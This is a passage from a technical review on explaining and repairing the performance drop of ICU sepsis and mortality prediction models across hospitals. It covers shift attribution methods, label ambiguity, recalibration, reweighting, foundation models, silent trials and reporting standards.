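Few teams have a full causal diagram. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, need only a division of the inputs into baseline variables W, such as demographics, and other variables Z, such as diagnoses. They replace the source's distributions with the target's in a fixed order, which gives

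change in loss = Λ_W + Λ_Z + Λ_Y

where Λ_W is the effect of changing P(W), Λ_Z the further effect of changing P(Z | W), and Λ_Y the further effect of changing P(Y | W, Z). This is credit under a single order, as when the analysts in the first example always aligned the label first. The order is reasonable if age and sex influence diagnoses and the reverse is impossible.

The team then breaks Λ_Z and Λ_Y down by variable. For a set of variables s, they calculate how the loss would have changed in each group of patients if only s had shifted, and compare this with the change when everything in that part shifts:

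v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the full change within a group and Δ_s is the change from s alone. A value of 1 means that s reproduces the whole pattern across groups. Averaging over sets, again with Shapley values, gives each variable a score. Unlike most earlier methods, this one comes with valid confidence intervals, at least in large samples. But calculating Δ_s for the inputs still requires the causal assumption that the variables in s influence the rest of Z, which can't be true of every set.

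Feng and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained the model on a safety-net hospital's general patients, then applied it to those with heart failure, using 3,750 records from each group. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mostly because the inputs were distributed differently. The two highest-scoring diagnoses were drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

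That agreement is encouraging, but clinicians can often find an explanation for a result once they have seen it. Both groups came from the same hospital and record system. When two ICUs are compared, a high score for a diagnosis could also mean that staff at one site record it more often.

### Sparse attribution of concept shift

When P(Y | X) has changed, analysts want to know which inputs have a different relationship with the outcome. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the source model fixed and learn a small correction from target patients:

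g(E[Y | X] at target) = h(X) + δ₁X₁ + δ₂X₂ + … + δ_pX_p

Here h(X) is the source model's prediction and g puts risks on a suitable scale, such as log-odds. The team chooses the δ values that minimise

average loss on target patients + λ · (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_p|)

The penalty λ shrinks most corrections to exactly zero, so the inputs with nonzero corrections are those whose relationship with the outcome appears to have changed. Suppose a model trained on medical patients moves to an ICU that mostly treats people after heart surgery. A negative correction for vasopressors would mean that these drugs indicate less risk there than among the medical patients.

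The method assumes that a few inputs can describe most of the change. One version guards against chance findings by making an artificial copy of each input that has the same correlations but no link to the outcome. An input counts as shifted only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

The researchers used three health datasets: readmissions of patients with diabetes, hospitalisations for COVID-19 before and after the Omicron variant, and hospital costs in SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill patients. They first introduced shifts into a few randomly chosen inputs and checked whether the method could find them. The version with artificial copies separated shifted inputs from the others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for three alternatives. With target data from only 100 patients, it found more than half of the shifted inputs in SUPPORT2.

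With the real shifts, corrections to fewer than a third of the inputs recovered 90% of the lost performance, while reweighting to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift can't explain the losses, but the reweighting result is weak evidence for this. They suspect their samples were too small for reweighting to work well. Reweighting also measures only the loss that retraining can repair, and retraining can't make a harder group of patients easier to rank.

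In the COVID-19 data, the most important correction was for respiratory failure, and it was negative. This fits clinical reports that Omicron affected the lungs less severely than the previous variant. But a change in how hospitals recorded respiratory failure could produce the same correction. Lyu and colleagues leave distinguishing label changes from measurement changes to future work, though this is often the main question for an ICU sepsis model.

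### Tools that describe the data

Some tools describe how two datasets differ without measuring any effect on a model. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, look for a transport map, a rule T that turns source data into something resembling target data. They choose the map that minimises

E[‖x − T(x)‖²] + λ · D(T(source), target)

where the first term penalises large movements and D measures how far the result still is from the target data. To keep the map readable, they either let it change only a few variables or divide patients into clusters and move each cluster by a fixed amount.

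Without such restrictions, many maps fit the same data. Suppose the source has two patients, with lactates of 1 and 3 mmol/l, and the target has two with lactates of 2 and 4. Adding 1 to every value turns the source values into the target values, and so does changing 1 to 4 and 3 to 2. The formula selects the first map because its squared movements sum to 2 instead of 10. But the two datasets contain different people, so the map doesn't show a change in any patient's lactate. The map would be the same if the target's patients were sicker or if its analyser read 1 mmol/l too high.

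*What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) criticises this approach for capturing only shifts in averages. The paper's toolbox instead shows analysts actual examples. One tool finds the records that analysts would have to remove to make the same variables important in both datasets. Another picks typical cases and compares how many similar cases each dataset contains. The toolbox requires no causal knowledge. The paper's case studies include heart signals and mammograms.

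In an ICU study, a tool like this could show that the source has hardly any patients resembling the target's heart surgery cases, but not how much AUROC the model loses as a result. Feng and colleagues point out that a variable can shift a lot without affecting performance if the model hardly uses it.

### Why two hospitals can't settle the question

The Boston sepsis model's AUROC fell by 0.17 in Berlin. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* lists patient populations, documentation, available features, sepsis definitions and the timing of laboratory tests as possible reasons, but Do and colleagues didn't test how much each contributed. Because all of these differ between the two hospitals, a single comparison can't show how much of the drop each one caused. Adding more patients from Boston and Berlin would make the estimate of the total drop more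 precise, but it wouldn't separate the causes.

Some patients have no counterpart at the other site. Salzburg's database excludes a medical ICU, so a comparison with a hospital that has such a unit would put many patients outside the shared population. If Salzburg is the source, this also violates the assumption behind the Shapley method, because reweighting can't create patients who aren't in the data.

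Important variables may also be missing. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a model developed on MIMIC-IV. The researchers wanted to test it on the Amsterdam database, which lacked two clotting measures, carbon dioxide and a score for other illnesses, so they trained a second model on the variables in both databases and tested that instead. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping*, which uses the same two databases, drops albumin, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and central venous pressure because at least one database had too few values.

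Using only shared variables makes the test possible, but it then measures the loss of the reduced model, not the full one. The effect of a missing variable can also appear as a change in P(Y | X). This happened with education in the census data, and it could happen with admission type in Bern, where the database doesn't record it.

For sepsis, the hardest problem is that no database records whether a patient truly had an infection. In an invented example, sepsis is recorded for 20% of patients at the source and 40% of patients with the same inputs at the target. Sepsis may be more common among these patients at the target, or the two sites may record it differently, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

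| | True sepsis | True cases labelled septic | Other patients labelled septic | Recorded sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Target, looser label rule | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Target, more true sepsis | 47% | 80% | 5% | 40% |

The same recorded data could come from the same kind of patients labelled under a looser, less accurate rule for infection, or from sicker patients labelled under the original rule. Any method that uses only those data will give the same answer in both cases, so it can't determine how much of the loss is due to each cause. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Clinicians could review a random sample of charts to narrow the range of possible answers, but they would sometimes disagree about who was infected.

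Even the time of sepsis onset can be uncertain. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Healthcare*, a sepsis study with external validation at a Spanish hospital, had to rely on the medical team's estimate that onset came between 24 and 48 hours.

Causal direction creates a similar ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts Y as φX. In one version Y causes X, and the average of Y rises from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other X causes Y, and the average of X rises by the same amount. The model's squared error increases by

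(1 − φ)² · (μ₂² − μ₁²)

in both. All of the loss should go to Y's mechanism in the first version and to X's in the second, but the size of the loss gives no clue which is right. In this simple example, the spread of the data would help to tell them apart. The researchers stress that observational data can't generally reveal the direction of causation.

Significance tests don't solve these problems, although researchers often use them to look for shift. The Spanish study tested each of its 27 variables separately and adjusted for the number of tests. In Feng and colleagues' readmission data, a similar comparison of averages flagged nearly every variable, so it did little to show what had caused the loss.

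Larger samples make this problem worse. The Boston and Berlin datasets contain so many stays that, with a standard deviation in age of about 17 years, a difference of five months in average age would be statistically significant even after adjusting for 27 tests, though it would not make a sepsis model fail.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Analysts can learn more by changing one thing at a time in data they already have. They don't retrain the model, so each experiment only requires preparing the data and scoring the model again.

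The first change to try for sepsis is relabelling both sites under one rule that both can compute, which often means using antibiotics alone. If the loss shrinks, the difference between the rules contributed to it. Any remaining loss can still come partly from the label, because the same rule can select different kinds of patients at each site, as Moor's overlap tests suggested.

Earlier sections described tests for the other three causes. Analysts can hide pre-admission data at the site that has more of it, match patients on admission type, and delete measurements from the source data until measurement rates match the target's.

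Analysts can address the problem of order by testing all 16 combinations of these four changes, with each change either made or not. Testing each change only on its own would not solve it. From the 16 results, they can calculate each cause's credit under all 24 possible orders, then report its lowest and highest credit along with the Shapley average. If the label's credit ranges from 0.05 to 0.08 and the pre-admission data's from 0.00 to 0.01, the label clearly matters more. In the first example, the ranges for the label (0.05 to 0.08) and the mix (0.03 to 0.06) overlap, so calling the label the main cause would be premature.

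Analysts should keep the same stays in all 16 versions, because otherwise the differences between versions would partly reflect which stays were excluded. They also need enough cases. With only 50 septic patients, as in the earlier example, the standard error of a single AUROC is as large as some of the credits. Scoring the same patients in every version cancels part of this error, and analysts can estimate the rest by resampling whole patients.

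Experiments within two hospitals also can't reproduce differences that nobody recorded, such as monitors that give different readings for the same patient. Including more hospitals can help, because causes that change together between one pair of sites may change separately between another pair.

In the four-database study, the Boston sepsis model's transfer gap was largest in Amsterdam, at 0.052, compared with 0.043 in Bern and 0.037 in eICU. This rules out missing cultures as the main reason the model transferred poorly. If they were, the gap should be larger in Bern and eICU, where the team inferred infection from antibiotics alone, than in Amsterdam, where cultures were available. The label may still matter, but something else must contribute in Amsterdam, and its many surgical patients are an obvious candidate.

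Three targets are too few to assign the loss to causes in much more detail. With dozens of hospitals, analysts could calculate the loss at each and relate it to the hospital's surgical share, label rule and measurement rates. The eICU database is the natural place to start, although Rockenschaub's team had only about 46 sepsis cases for each eICU hospital it kept. Each hospital's AUROC would therefore be imprecise, but the errors would partly average out across hospitals. Causes could still be hard to separate if, for example, the hospitals that do the most surgery also order the most tests.

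All of those hospitals are American, and most published evidence also relies on US data. Of the 84 externally validated studies in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 77 used at least one US dataset, 67 used MIMIC, and 15 used European data. Research on so few sites can't show which differences between hospitals matter in general.

### Causal diagrams and what they assume

Butler and colleagues argue that analysts should draw a causal diagram before choosing a method. They add a square node for the site, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism differs between sites. For a sepsis model, the site might have arrows to admission type, to the tests that staff order and to the recorded label. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same at each site. For example, an analyst who draws no arrow from the site to death assumes that patients with the same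 illness and treatment are equally likely to die at both hospitals.

Different causes can produce the same change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the recorded variables. The disease process may differ, a hidden factor may have become more common, or the data may include different patients. Each cause calls for a different response, and only knowledge from outside the data can distinguish them.

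A diagram can also reveal problems before anyone has data from the new site. Butler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts severe dementia partly from prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. One clinic prescribes it only once symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there is a sign that severe dementia is near. It is a much weaker sign at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. Drawing an arrow from the clinic to the prescription makes this problem visible in advance. In the ICU, an arrow from the hospital to antibiotics would raise the same concern about Amsterdam's preventive courses.

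The causal diagram is itself an assumption. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some influences, such as professional norms and policy targets, may not fit into a formal model. A wrong diagram can also produce a result that looks normal. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the arrow in a simulated example, their method divided the loss between the mechanisms of the wrong diagram. The credits would still have added up to the full loss, so an analyst would have seen no sign of the error.

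An attribution from a single causal diagram is hard to trust, so analysts who disagree about the diagram can each draw one, repeat the attribution and see which results change. Suppose one diagram has an arrow from the hospital to the sepsis label and another has an arrow from the hospital to true infection instead. Running more attribution methods on the same records won't settle the disagreement, but relabelling both sites under one rule and reviewing some of the charts might.

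## Choosing a repair and deciding whether to use the model

Even a rough attribution helps a hospital choose a repair, because a repair for one cause usually does nothing for another.

### Matching repairs to causes

| Cause | Repair | What the target site must supply | How the repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different admission mix | Add admission type as an input or reweight the source patients, then retrain | Its patients' inputs, but no outcomes | Patients with the same inputs run different risks, or the source has no similar patients |
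| Different infection rule | Relabel the source patients under a rule both sites can compute, then retrain | Times of antibiotics and cultures, and knowledge of local protocols | The shared rule selects different kinds of patients at each site |
| Different records from before the ICU | Delete from the source data whatever the target lacks, then retrain | A list of what its live system holds at each hour | The model loses useful information |
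| Different observation pattern | Drop counts and missingness indicators and retrain, or retrain on target data | Nothing for dropping inputs, labelled patients for retraining on target data | Last values and slopes still depend on how often staff measure |
| Different outcome frequency | Recalibrate the predicted risks | Its outcome rate, or a sample of labelled patients | The ranking doesn't improve, and a wrong label produces wrong risks |

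Analysts should repair the label first, because they use it to fit or test every other repair. If preventive antibiotics raise the recorded sepsis rate from 20% to 40%, a model recalibrated on those records will predict an average risk of 40%.

Recalibration is the cheapest repair because the model itself doesn't change. A common method fits

logit(new risk) = a + b · logit(old risk)

where logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Under label shift, b is 1 and the hospital needs only a. In the earlier example, where the death rate doubled from 10% to 20%, a is ln 2.25, or 0.81. A fairly small sample is enough to estimate it. If 50 of 500 patients die, the 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 7% to 13%, which is precise enough to reveal a twofold error.

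The slope b matters when predictions are too cautious or too extreme. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports slopes between 2.78 and 3.53 for models that predict death, even after retraining on each hospital's own data. With a slope of 3, when the predicted odds double, the actual odds rise eightfold. A locally retrained model therefore still needs a calibration check.

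A single recalibration curve that always rises leaves the ranking of patients and the AUROC unchanged, but separate curves for surgical and medical patients can change both. In the earlier example of admission mix, separate curves would correct the predicted risks for both groups without retraining the model, provided that the live system has access to the admission type.

If the hospital has enough labelled patients, retraining on target data is a better repair for shifts in observation patterns than dropping the pattern inputs. Pike's models regained the benefit of those inputs after retraining on sparser records.

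### Reweighting source patients

Reweighting for training works like the reweighting by admission type described earlier, but it can use every input. Analysts can get the weights from a site classifier, as Schrouff's team did. If there are equal numbers of patients from each site and the classifier gives a source patient an 80% chance of coming from the target, that patient gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

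Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tested this on 3,031 eICU patients, 1,431 of them with sepsis, using six vital signs. They created the shift themselves by dividing patients into two clusters by blood pressure, then training on one and testing on the other. They compared four ways of estimating the weights.

| Model | AUROC, unweighted | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, target labels added to training |
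|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.707 | 0.790 |
| Random forest | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.820 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.715 | 0.802 |

The best weights recovered between 19% and 38% of the possible gain. This range is optimistic because a hospital without outcome labels couldn't tell which of the four methods was best. Better ranking also didn't guarantee more accurate risk estimates. One of the two methods that tied for the best neural network AUROC worsened the network's Brier score from 0.210 to 0.234.

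Theory predicts small gains from weighting. Covariate shift doesn't change the risk for given inputs, so a flexible model with enough data has already learned that risk. Weights mainly help a model too simple to fit all patients, by making it fit the target's patients best. Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, gained the most.

The researchers also simulated concept shift by replacing the outcomes of some test patients without changing their inputs. All three models fell below an AUROC of 0.40, and with weights they scored between 0.33 and 0.44. The method corrects for shifts in the inputs, and there were none here, so the correct weight for every patient was about 1.

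### Training methods designed to generalise

Reweighting requires data from the target. Other methods use only source data from several hospitals and are meant to produce a model that will work at a new one.

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five such methods with ordinary pooled training, which minimises the average error over all source patients. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever database has the largest errors. VREx penalises differences in error between databases, and CORAL trains the network to represent patients from every database with similar averages and correlations. The other two methods were Fishr and MLDG. The comparison covered three outcomes in each of four test databases, giving 12 tests.

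No method consistently beat pooled training. GroupDRO came closest, with a statistically significant improvement in two tests and no significant loss in the other ten. VREx produced the largest gain and some of the largest losses, all for kidney injury.

| Test database | AUROC, pooled training | AUROC, VREx |
|---|---|---|
| HiRID | 0.683 | 0.754 |
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 |
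| MIMIC-IV | 0.835 | 0.746 |

VREx was the right choice for Bern but not for the other hospitals, and no one could have known this from the source data. Pooled training is the safer default, but pooled models often overestimated risk, so they need recalibration at the target hospital.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, found a similar result for changes over time within MIMIC-IV. They predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the start of ventilation from data available four hours after ICU admission. For models trained on patients from 2008–2010, AUROC fell most on sepsis, by 0.090 by 2017–2019. Methods designed to generalise did about as well as ordinary training on 2008–2016 data, even when they also received up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from the final period. Newer data helped more. Adding patients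 from 2011–2016 to ordinary training raised AUROC by up to 0.049, and models trained on 2017–2019 data did better still, by up to 0.071.

Anchor regression has given more encouraging results. Londschien and colleagues minimise

Σ [ Σ (y − ŷ)² + (γ − 1) · n · (average of y − ŷ)² ]

where the outer sum runs over databases, the inner sum over the n observations in each, and ŷ is the prediction. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a model that is too high or too low on average in any one database, which discourages it from relying on relationships that vary between hospitals. Vasopressors raise blood pressure everywhere, for example, but the link between receiving them and dying depends on how readily doctors prescribe them.

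The team also built a version with boosted decision trees and tested both versions on nine databases with 400,000 patients. For boosted trees predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the penalty could reduce squared error by around 1% in four databases and 3% in a Chinese children's ICU. Even these small gains matter, because in several databases a model trained only on local data would need about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match the version without the penalty.

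A hospital might not get the full gain, because it has to choose γ without target data. The team's method for choosing γ, which leaves out one source database at a time, usually picked a value between 1 and 4. That was reasonable for ordinary adult ICUs but too low for the most unusual databases, where the penalty could have helped most. The study also didn't include sepsis, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helps when hospitals define the outcome differently.

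### One shared model or local training

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for one model that works everywhere or to train a separate model at each hospital.

The best case for a shared model comes from foundation models, which learn from a large collection of records, usually without outcome labels, and can then be used for many tasks. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* presents ICareFM, trained on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. It outperformed conventional models and earlier foundation models, and its evaluation included hospitals absent from the training data. According to Londschien and colleagues, using it at a new hospital is as useful as having data from several thousand local patients. A unit with 500 admissions a year would need many years to collect that much data.

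Shared models can also reduce the number of labelled patients a hospital needs. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* continued training a model, pretrained on Stanford records, on unlabelled records from a Toronto children's hospital and from MIMIC-IV. Across eight prediction tasks, the model then needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match boosted decision trees trained on all the local data. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports that its model, fine-tuned on 30% of the local data, beat models trained from scratch on all of it. This held in every external database except eICU, which has far more patients.

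*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) found that pretraining helped when up to 10,000 local samples were available. The benefit was clearest for a model pretrained on eICU and MIMIC-IV, then fine-tuned on MIMIC-III. Since both MIMIC databases come from the same hospital, this is weak evidence about moving a model to a new hospital.

Local training is most justified when the outcome or the way data are recorded depends on the hospital. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, the AUROC of models trained on Boston data to predict length of stay fell by 0.15 to 0.20 at Dresden's university hospital. When predicting death, the Boston models linked a lower concentration of inspired oxygen with a higher risk, but the Dresden models linked it with a lower one. This is probably because Dresden records room air as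 21% oxygen for patients who aren't on a ventilator. A local model learns the local convention, though applying the same convention to the Boston data might also resolve the conflict.

The two sides report very different estimates of how much local data makes outside data unnecessary.

| Study and model | Use of outside data | Local data at which outside data stopped helping |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, logistic regression | Pooled with local data | About 500 stays |
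| The same study, generalised additive model | Pooled with local data | About 1,250 stays |
| The same study, boosted trees | Pooled with local data | About 4,250 stays |
| Londschien and colleagues, boosted trees | Refitted to local data | About 10,000–50,000 patients |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the teams used the outside data. The Dresden team trained on 55,832 Boston stays together with the local ones. With 1,250 local stays, Boston stays outnumbered local ones by 45 to 1, so the model mostly learned Boston's patterns. Londschien's team kept the structure of the trees learned elsewhere and moved their predictions towards the local data, using cross-validation to decide how far. The Dresden results are therefore good evidence against simple pooling, but not against adapting a shared model.

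The estimate of 10,000 to 50,000 patients applies to the five most typical databases. An ICU with Bern's rate of about 3,800 stays a year would need roughly three to 13 years to collect that many. For the Chinese children's ICU, outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients when predicting lactate or creatinine.

Pardo and colleagues took neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV to predict death and discharge within 48 hours, and tested three ways of applying them to three other databases. They used each model unchanged, retrained it on local data starting from its MIMIC-IV weights, and trained a new model on local data from scratch.

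| Outcome and database | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, retrained from Boston | AUROC, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| Death, eICU | 0.834 | 0.955 | about 0.95, one run 0.77 |
| Death, HiRID | 0.868 | 0.986 | about 0.97, one run 0.71 |
| Discharge, Amsterdam | 0.651 | 0.815 | 0.823 |
| Discharge, eICU | 0.552 | 0.698 | 0.716 |
| Discharge, HiRID | 0.570 | 0.734 | 0.759 |

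For predicting deaths, starting from the Boston model helped mainly by preventing the occasional failed run. It improved on successful local runs by less than 0.02. Retraining only the network's final layers in Amsterdam gave 0.926, so the layer that processes trends over time also had to change. Not every frozen model fails as badly in Amsterdam as the unchanged Boston model did. Pardo and colleagues cite another that scored about 0.87 there.

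The Boston model had no clear advantage in predicting discharge. When the team accounted for repeated predictions from the same patient, the differences were small and went in both directions. The researchers still recommend training discharge models locally, because discharge depends on free beds and unit policy as well as the patient's condition.

The choice of repair depends on the outcome and on how many labelled patients the hospital has. With no labels, the hospital can use only a shared model. With a few hundred to several thousand labelled patients, adapting a shared model is usually best for outcomes that depend on physiology, though it is worth comparing the result with a simple local model. It is harder to say whether sepsis is such an outcome, because infection is physiological but the sepsis label depends on local practice. Pretraining without labels doesn't avoid this problem,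 since the hospital still needs sepsis labels to fine-tune and test the model.

Local tuning also doesn't guarantee similar results everywhere. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own patients. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits. The original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, but tuning may not explain the whole improvement, because Epic also changed the type of model.

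### Running the model silently

Once a repaired model does well on stored records, a hospital can test it in a silent trial, where the software stores the model's predictions for current patients without showing them to staff. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they show how a model behaves in new conditions without affecting care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at a London children's hospital, covering 1,052 heart admissions, with monthly results.

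A silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in stored data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists such problems as inputs that don't arrive reliably, changes in missing data, delays, and too many alarms. A silent trial can't show that patients benefit, because that requires a study in which staff see the predictions.

Hiding a sepsis model's predictions from clinicians during testing also keeps those predictions from affecting the labels. If an alarm prompts a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, the patient now has a recorded suspected infection, and the alarm may count as correct even if there was no infection. Early treatment can also prevent the organ failure that the model predicted, which makes a useful alarm look false.

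The trial has to be long enough to include sufficient cases. In a unit that admits 1,500 patients a year, 5% of whom develop sepsis, collecting 50 cases takes eight months, and the 95% interval for AUROC would still extend about 0.08 either way. Checks of inputs and alarm counts don't need outcomes, so they can produce clear results within weeks.

### Thresholds, admission types and stopping conditions

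Thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals. Epic's model gives scores from 0 to 100, and Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of septic patients took a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended 25 for initial evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system. With the locally tuned models, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

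A hospital can set the alarm threshold based on how many alarms its staff can handle. After any recalibration, analysts use the silent trial to find the threshold that produces that number with the planned silencing between alarms. They then check how many cases the model catches at that threshold and how early. If nurses could respond to only 20 of the 67 daily false alarms calculated earlier for a Berlin ward, the threshold would have to rise and the model would miss more cases. If it then caught too few to be useful, the hospital should not switch it on.

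The hospital also has to decide who receives the alarms and how the recipients should respond. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, found that studies address these questions inconsistently.

A hospital should report alarm rates, calibration and missed cases separately for elective surgical, emergency surgical and medical patients. Overall results can look acceptable even when the model alarms constantly after heart surgery and rarely warns about medical patients. With 50 cases in total, some groups will have too few for a meaningful AUROC, but false alarms are common enough to compare between groups. The hospital could use the model only for medical patients if it works well for them.

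There is little guidance on when to stop. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in 2026, found that silent trials aren't yet standardised and that little direct evidence shows how organisations monitor and retire models. Hospitals therefore need to set their own conditions before the trial begins. Reasonable grounds for stopping or pausing include:

- alarms exceed the agreed daily number for several weeks
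- an important input is missing or late much more often than in the test data
- predicted risks are far from observed frequencies in one admission group
- the hospital changes its record system, antibiotic protocol or testing schedule

A change in the label should lead to a new silent test even if the model still seems to work, because it can hide a change in performance.

### Reporting labels and time windows

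Other hospitals can judge the results only if they know how the analysts defined sepsis and which hours they scored. A report should give:

- the infection rule, including the number of antibiotic doses, any culture requirement and the preventive courses that analysts removed
- the longest allowed gap between antibiotic and culture, in each order
- the starting SOFA score and the event that marks onset
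- time zero, and how much earlier data the model received
- the number of patients excluded for early onset, by admission type
- the end point for patients without sepsis

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* is a good example of how to describe labels, because it explains Berlin's three-day rule in enough detail for another team to apply it.

Wong and colleagues describe the standard time limits in reverse, accepting an antibiotic from 72 hours before a culture to 24 hours after it. This may be a slip in the text, but the two versions would label some patients differently. They clearly report that they exclude from their AUROCs patients whose sepsis met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These cases accounted for 30% of septic visits in Michigan and 10% at Emory.

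The time of prediction can matter even more. Pardo and colleagues scored their mortality models on the last 48 hours of each stay, when survivors were nearly ready to leave. The AUROCs were 0.955 to 0.986, but the team states that these don't measure early warning. When they moved the window back by 24 hours, the AUROCs fell to between 0.824 and 0.906.
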